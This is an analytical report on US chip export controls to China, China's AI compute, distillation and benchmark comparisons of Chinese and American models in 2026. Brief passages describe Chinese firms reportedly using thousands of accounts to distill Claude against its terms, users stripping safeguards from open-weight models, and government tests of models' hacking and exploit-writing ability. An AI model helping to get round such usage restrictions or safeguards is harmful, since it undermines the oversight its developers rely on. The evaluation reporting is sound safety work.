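If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could have sent at most 200,000 to China. Sending the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25 percent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

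The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales of H200 chips to China faster. But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Part of the delay was on the Chinese side. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, after the Chinese government began issuing import licences case by case. The US government had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

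In its third quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China from its Hopper range, which includes the H200. In mid-November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, though the US government had approved the sales, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### The rules since November 2026

The announcement came a day after BIS published a new rule aimed mainly at rented chips. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent one abroad. Michael Lawler, a member of Congress, had called this "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

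The rule took effect on 19 November. Under its main change, an exporter now needs a licence for any advanced chip it knows will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes (see the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That limit equals the compute of about 760 H200s. A frontier training run uses many thousands of chips, so no Chinese developer could do one below the limit. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several sites, because BIS adds together the compute of data centres that share work over a network.

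The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Shipments to qualifying American companies there are exempt, but whoever exports or transfers the chips must report them. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to make advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved. BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule as well, including the controls on model parameters.

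The January policy on the H200 appears to remain in place, so Nvidia could apply to sell the chip in China again. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so Chinese developers may still be training models on rented American chips in December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. Bessent, the treasury secretary, had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against one company.

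That company was Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. It is also suspected of sending chips to China illegally. Singapore investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent on elsewhere, and Malaysia opened its own inquiry. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, but nobody has said publicly how many of the chips reached China.

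### How much compute China has

Smuggling is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave few records. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate.

A rough comparison of smuggling with China's other sources of chips uses the 2026 production plans of Huawei and Cambricon. It assumes that each of their chips does half the work of an H200, that licensed Nvidia chips cost $30,000 each, and that smuggling continued at its 2024 rate.

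| Source of chips, 2026 | Number of chips | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Cambricon | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Licensed Nvidia sales in the third quarter | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| **Total** | **1,470,000** | **845,000** |

On these assumptions, Chinese-made chips supply about three-quarters of the new compute. If each one did only a quarter of the work of an H200, their share would fall to about 59 percent. The table leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

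American companies are adding far more. If Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent a third of their planned $500 billion on $40,000 chips, each able to do twice the work of an H200, they would add the equivalent of more than 8 million H200s, about ten times the total in the table.

The two countries' shares of existing compute were less lopsided. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found about 75 percent of computing performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and Chinese owners may be more secretive about theirs. They classified each machine by location, so a cluster in Malaysia used by ByteDance would not count as Chinese.

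### Whether the controls help or hurt China

Supporters of the controls can point to this difference in compute and to the trouble Chinese companies take to get American chips. Chinese companies would not rent data centres in Malaysia or buy from smugglers if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful. Liang's complaint about the chip ban is also strong evidence, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its effect.

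Huang made the best-known case against the controls in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". He argued that if Nvidia leaves, its customers will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips, and Chinese programmers will learn to write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Huang had an obvious interest in selling to China, but this argument does not depend on his motives. By August, James was reporting that Chinese chips had cornered the market and that the H200 had arrived too late.

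However, it is unclear how much of this the controls caused. Chinese planners had made technological self-reliance a priority in the five-year plan that began in 2016, well before the controls. Chinese officials also chose to limit imports of the H200. Ending the controls might therefore bring Nvidia less business than Huang hoped, at least while Beijing prefers Chinese chips.

The controls on chipmaking machines also work against the effect Huang feared. When Chinese buyers can't get Nvidia's chips, they want more from Huawei, but Huawei can supply them only if its factories have good enough machines. Many of these machines are made in the Netherlands and Japan. The Associated Press reported that some US senators want to compel both countries to match American restrictions.

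Another objection is that the controls led Chinese developers to learn to do more with less computing power. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this in research papers and on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models, relative to American research. The team also counted "forks", copies of a project that programmers make in order to change it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones.

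The Chinese increase was about twelve times the American one, but it was only one extra copy per project every seven weeks. A bigger problem for the result is that ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls. Chinese researchers might also have turned to cheaper models anyway, because their customers wanted low prices. Jin and colleagues report an association and do not claim to have shown a cause.

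DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. Meta used 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100 chip to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at large scale. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too and, with more chips, gain more from them. Efficient methods help China catch up with older models but do not eliminate an American lead in chips.

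The controls could hold China back now and still strengthen its chip industry later. Suppose they halve China's supply of AI chips today but make that supply grow by 60 percent a year instead of 40. For a little over five years, China would have less compute than it would have had without the controls, and after that it would have more. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who expect AGI soon tend to favour the controls. Someone who expects the competition to last for decades has more reason to worry that the controls will strengthen Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

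### Whether compute settles the matter

The AI Index shows the United States and China drawing closer in AI capability while they move apart in investment. Chinese models would be far behind if capability depended only on money and chips. Algorithms, the methods developers use to train and run models, are probably part of the reason they are not.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in what models can do (Kaplan 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. This is a notable admission because Anthropic's chief executive argues for chip controls. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

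A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is within reach of the largest Chinese companies. An H200 performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips for a little over three months. That is less than a third of the 100,000 H200s that ByteDance was reportedly allowed to buy. The export controls in force in 2026 could not have stopped such a company from training one model of this size if it had the necessary expertise.

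Developers also improve models after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at prediction, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Most of the gain must have come from later training with rewards. That stage also takes compute, and the scores do not indicate how much.

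Progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, has also sped up. The prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis by the evaluation group METR. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the speedup came from better methods and how much from more chips.

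Followers benefit most from better methods when those methods spread. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. An older estimate for 2012 to 2023 was a factor of three a year, but it covered only the first stage of training. These rates give a rough idea of how long a chip shortage delays a follower. The table shows when a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model if it had access to the best methods.

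| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Delay from having a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| By a factor of 3 | 25 months |
| By a factor of 16 | 10 months |
| By a factor of 60 | 7 months |

If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls at the newer rates, even a tenfold advantage in chips gives American companies a lead of less than a year. Some of that fall may come from distillation. The lead would be longer if American companies prevented distillation and kept their methods secret.

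Compute matters more for finding new methods than for copying old ones, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, a country with equally good researchers but a tenth of the compute would progress at 35 percent of its rival's speed, and would need more than six times as much research labour to keep up.

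The disadvantage would grow if AI systems took over the research, because they run on chips too. In the same model, a country with a tenth of the chips could run a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as many experiments, and would progress at a tenth of the speed. Greenblatt's formula is a guess about how research works, and it leaves out everything the slower country could copy. Still, it gives the strongest reason to think the American lead in chips could matter more than it has so far.

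## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind American ones in performance, or up to nine months behind in time, although China has a tenth as many chips. In April 2026 Stanford HAI's AI Index put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent. Two weeks later CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. In November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the lag could reach nine months.

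All three figures could be right. The percentage compares two models' scores on one day, while the number of months is how long ago an American model first did what the best Chinese model can do now.

### What 2.7 percent means

The AI Index figure comes from Arena, a website where users type a request, read two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the ByteDance model's score.

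Only the difference between two Arena scores has a clear meaning. A model that is 400 points ahead has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and a model that is 39 points ahead wins about 56 percent of the time. The percentage gap between scores depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, Claude would still win 56 percent of the votes, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6 percent.

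The gap has narrowed. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A model with a 300-point lead wins about 85 percent of votes against the lower-rated model.

But Arena measures which answers people like. People may be happy with either model's version of a polite email, and they may not be able to tell which answer to a difficult proof is correct. So two models can be nearly level on Arena and far apart on hard work. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished above Opus 4.8, until recently Anthropic's flagship, in Arena's text ranking in July 2026. Within a week, government testers found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking.

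Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, separately put the gap at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the figure fell to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The gap has shrunk quickly, but that does not show how long the last 3 percent would take to close.

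### A small gap that takes seven months to close

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index, then looks up when an American model first reached each Chinese model's score. By this method, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

One of the models in the index shows how a small gap can be a long lag:

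- Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. It scored 145.1.
- The best American model at the time, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.3, so the Chinese model was 3.5 percent behind.
- OpenAI's o3 had passed 145.1 on 16 April 2025, nearly seven months earlier.

Estimates of the lag are only approximate. Kimi K2 Thinking's score on Epoch AI's index has a margin of error from 142.8 to 147.0. The best models gained about 14 points a year on the index between late 2024 and late 2025, so that margin alone is equal to about three and a half months of progress.

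The number of months a point represents can also change. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, by Epoch AI's count. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier therefore seems to have moved faster in 2026, so Chinese developers could be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability.

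### What the US government found

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks. Six of them show how much the choice of test matters.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% | 3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% | 7 |
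| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% | 39 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 78% | 34 |

The average gap is about 5 points on the first three tests and 35 on the last three. The mathematics and science tests have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. Developers can also train their models on the questions in public tests, deliberately or by accident, but not on those in PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private.

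CAISI combined all the results using a method that examiners use to compare students who took exams of different difficulty. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between them. As on Arena, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4's. GPT-5.5 would solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 had an even chance of solving. V4's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

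V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. But DeepSeek's technical paper says V4 trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in how American and Chinese models compare. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Outsiders cannot repeat the PortBench test. In CAISI's favour, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up, and reported that V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its estimate of an eight-month gap is also close to Epoch AI's average.

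Later Chinese models did better. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about level overall with GPT-5.2, then six months old. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6, then four months old. Z.ai had described the model's coding as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8.

Kimi K3 followed in July. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. The British and American governments tested only its hacking ability. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2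 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

### The leading models of autumn 2026

Rankings changed quickly over the autumn. Kimi K3 ranked third in July on the index of Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, but ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses the same base model as K3 but was trained further. K3.1 Pro outscored V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

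K3.1 Pro also came close to the American models at first. On the day of its release, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (53). A few days later Artificial Analysis made its index harder by adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions.

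By early December K3.1 Pro was in twelfth place with 47 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. No Chinese model was in the top ten, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* by the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026). The gap between K3.1 Pro and the leader had grown from 3 points to 18 in about six weeks, although K3.1 Pro had not changed. Part of the increase came from the harder tests and part from new American models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure whether a model can do long and difficult work. They also agree better with CAISI's results.

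Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was only two or three months behind the United States, or about one generation of models. His estimate was reasonable given the scores in early October, but it looks too optimistic after November.

None of these comparisons includes models that companies keep from the public. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. CAISI's tests of writing software exploits give some idea of how much such models could widen the gap. GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and China's GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first offered only to selected organisations, scored 57 percent. Including it widened the gap from 20 percentage points to 36. Chinese developers may be holding models back too, and nobody outside the companies can say how far apart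 the best ones are.

Unreleased models could also widen the gap by speeding up research. According to Qi, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, probably because Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The estimate is uncertain and covers only one company.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that a frontier model could cost less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it built R1 from. DeepSeek had calculated $5.6 million by multiplying the 2.8 million chip-hours of V3's final training run by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

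The report said the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost about $61 million at a rough guess of $30,000 each. The $5.6 million also didn't cover the extra training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later put that at $294,000, again counting only rented chip time.

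The figure was probably accurate for what it covered. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, including the training of V3. That is about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, which was released nearly two years earlier. But it was a mistake to compare the cost of one training run with an American company's entire budget, or with the cost of a data centre that will train many models.

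DeepSeek seems to have been early, rather than unique, in reaching R1's level of performance with the compute it used. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that took slightly more compute than R1 and scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index (139.6 to R1's 139.3). Three months later Kimi K2 Thinking scored nearly six points more than R1 with about the same compute.

The best Chinese models have grown, though. Kimi K3 has more than four times as many parameters as DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek has also raised billions of dollars, which suggests that reaching the frontier costs much more than $6 million.

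### How much distillation explains

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and developers often use it to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own best model. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

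The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. In February it disclosed that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it reported a larger campaign. Anthropic itself investigated and decided who was responsible, and it competes with the companies it named. Qi writes that those companies have not publicly confirmed all the details.

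Sixteen million exchanges could be a small amount of data for the first stage of a model's training and a large amount for later stages. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the total would be 32 billion, or 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens V3 learned from in its first stage. Good examples matter far more in the later stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples, one-twentieth of the number of exchanges Anthropic counted. A model could learn much more from a record of Claude finding a fault in a large program, trying a repair, failing and trying again than from the same amount of ordinary text.

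Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The technique is standard, but that does not address the complaint that the companies broke the terms of service and used thousands of accounts to distill American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

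Chinese models lose most ground on private tests, which fits the American view in one respect. A distilled model should do best on the kinds of task its developer copied and worse on unfamiliar ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at hacking. If Claude and GPT refuse many hacking requests, there would be fewer answers to copy. However, a model that wasn't distilled would also do worse on private tests if its developer had trained it too heavily on public benchmarks.

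Distillation also cannot explain everything. DeepSeek's savings on V3 came partly from the model's design and from how the company used its chips, neither of which it could have learned from Claude's answers. It is therefore safer to call distillation one factor among several than the main reason, though nobody has measured how large a factor it is.

The next year may provide better evidence, because American companies have begun to block large-scale copying. Qi points out that every improvement in Claude used to give Chinese developers a better model to distill from. If the lag grows now that they have less access to Claude, distillation was probably important. However, the United States tightened its chip controls at almost the same time, which could also explain a larger lag.

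### Use abroad and peak ability

Chinese companies are strongest in open-weight models. In August 2026 four of the five best came from China, and European companies including Siemens were experimenting with them, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

The most cited evidence of how much AI models are used comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter over the 30 days to early October, with about 85 trillion tokens, and that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third, with 55 trillion. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use. DeepSeek's total comes to 2.8 trillion tokens a day, while China's National Data Administration put the use of Chinese models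 at 140 trillion a day in March. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so OpenRouter's figures leave out many of those developers' best customers.

Downloads are no more reliable. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model had a tenth as many first-month downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. By that count, gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, had a better start than R1, the most famous Chinese one. Downloads also don't show whether anyone used the model afterward.

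Price explains much of the demand for Chinese models. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) found that three of them, from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, were comparable in intelligence to leading closed models at between half and a sixth of the price. The saving is less consistent against GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model similar in ability to V4. CAISI found that V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at its launch.

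Open weights also let a company run the model on its own computers, keep its data private and adapt the model to its work, and no foreign government can switch it off. But security officials worry that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of CAISI's ten requests to develop software exploits, even with its safeguards in place.

If the two countries are competing to supply the world's standard technology, as the White House's Action Plan says, foreign use of their models is a better sign of who is ahead than peak ability. A company that builds its products around Qwen or DeepSeek gives China some influence over the company's future choices. That influence may be weak, since programmers can often switch models by changing a few lines of code.

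In a race to superintelligence, peak ability matters far more than the number of customers. The country with the best model can use it to do research, and having many customers for an older model does not help its rival catch up. Scores on hard private tests are the best public evidence of peak ability, and they put the United States ahead by at least several months.

Chinese developers also earn less from their models than the token counts suggest, because open-weight models are free to download. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, about 1 percent of the smallest sum DeepSeek was trying to raise in October 2026.
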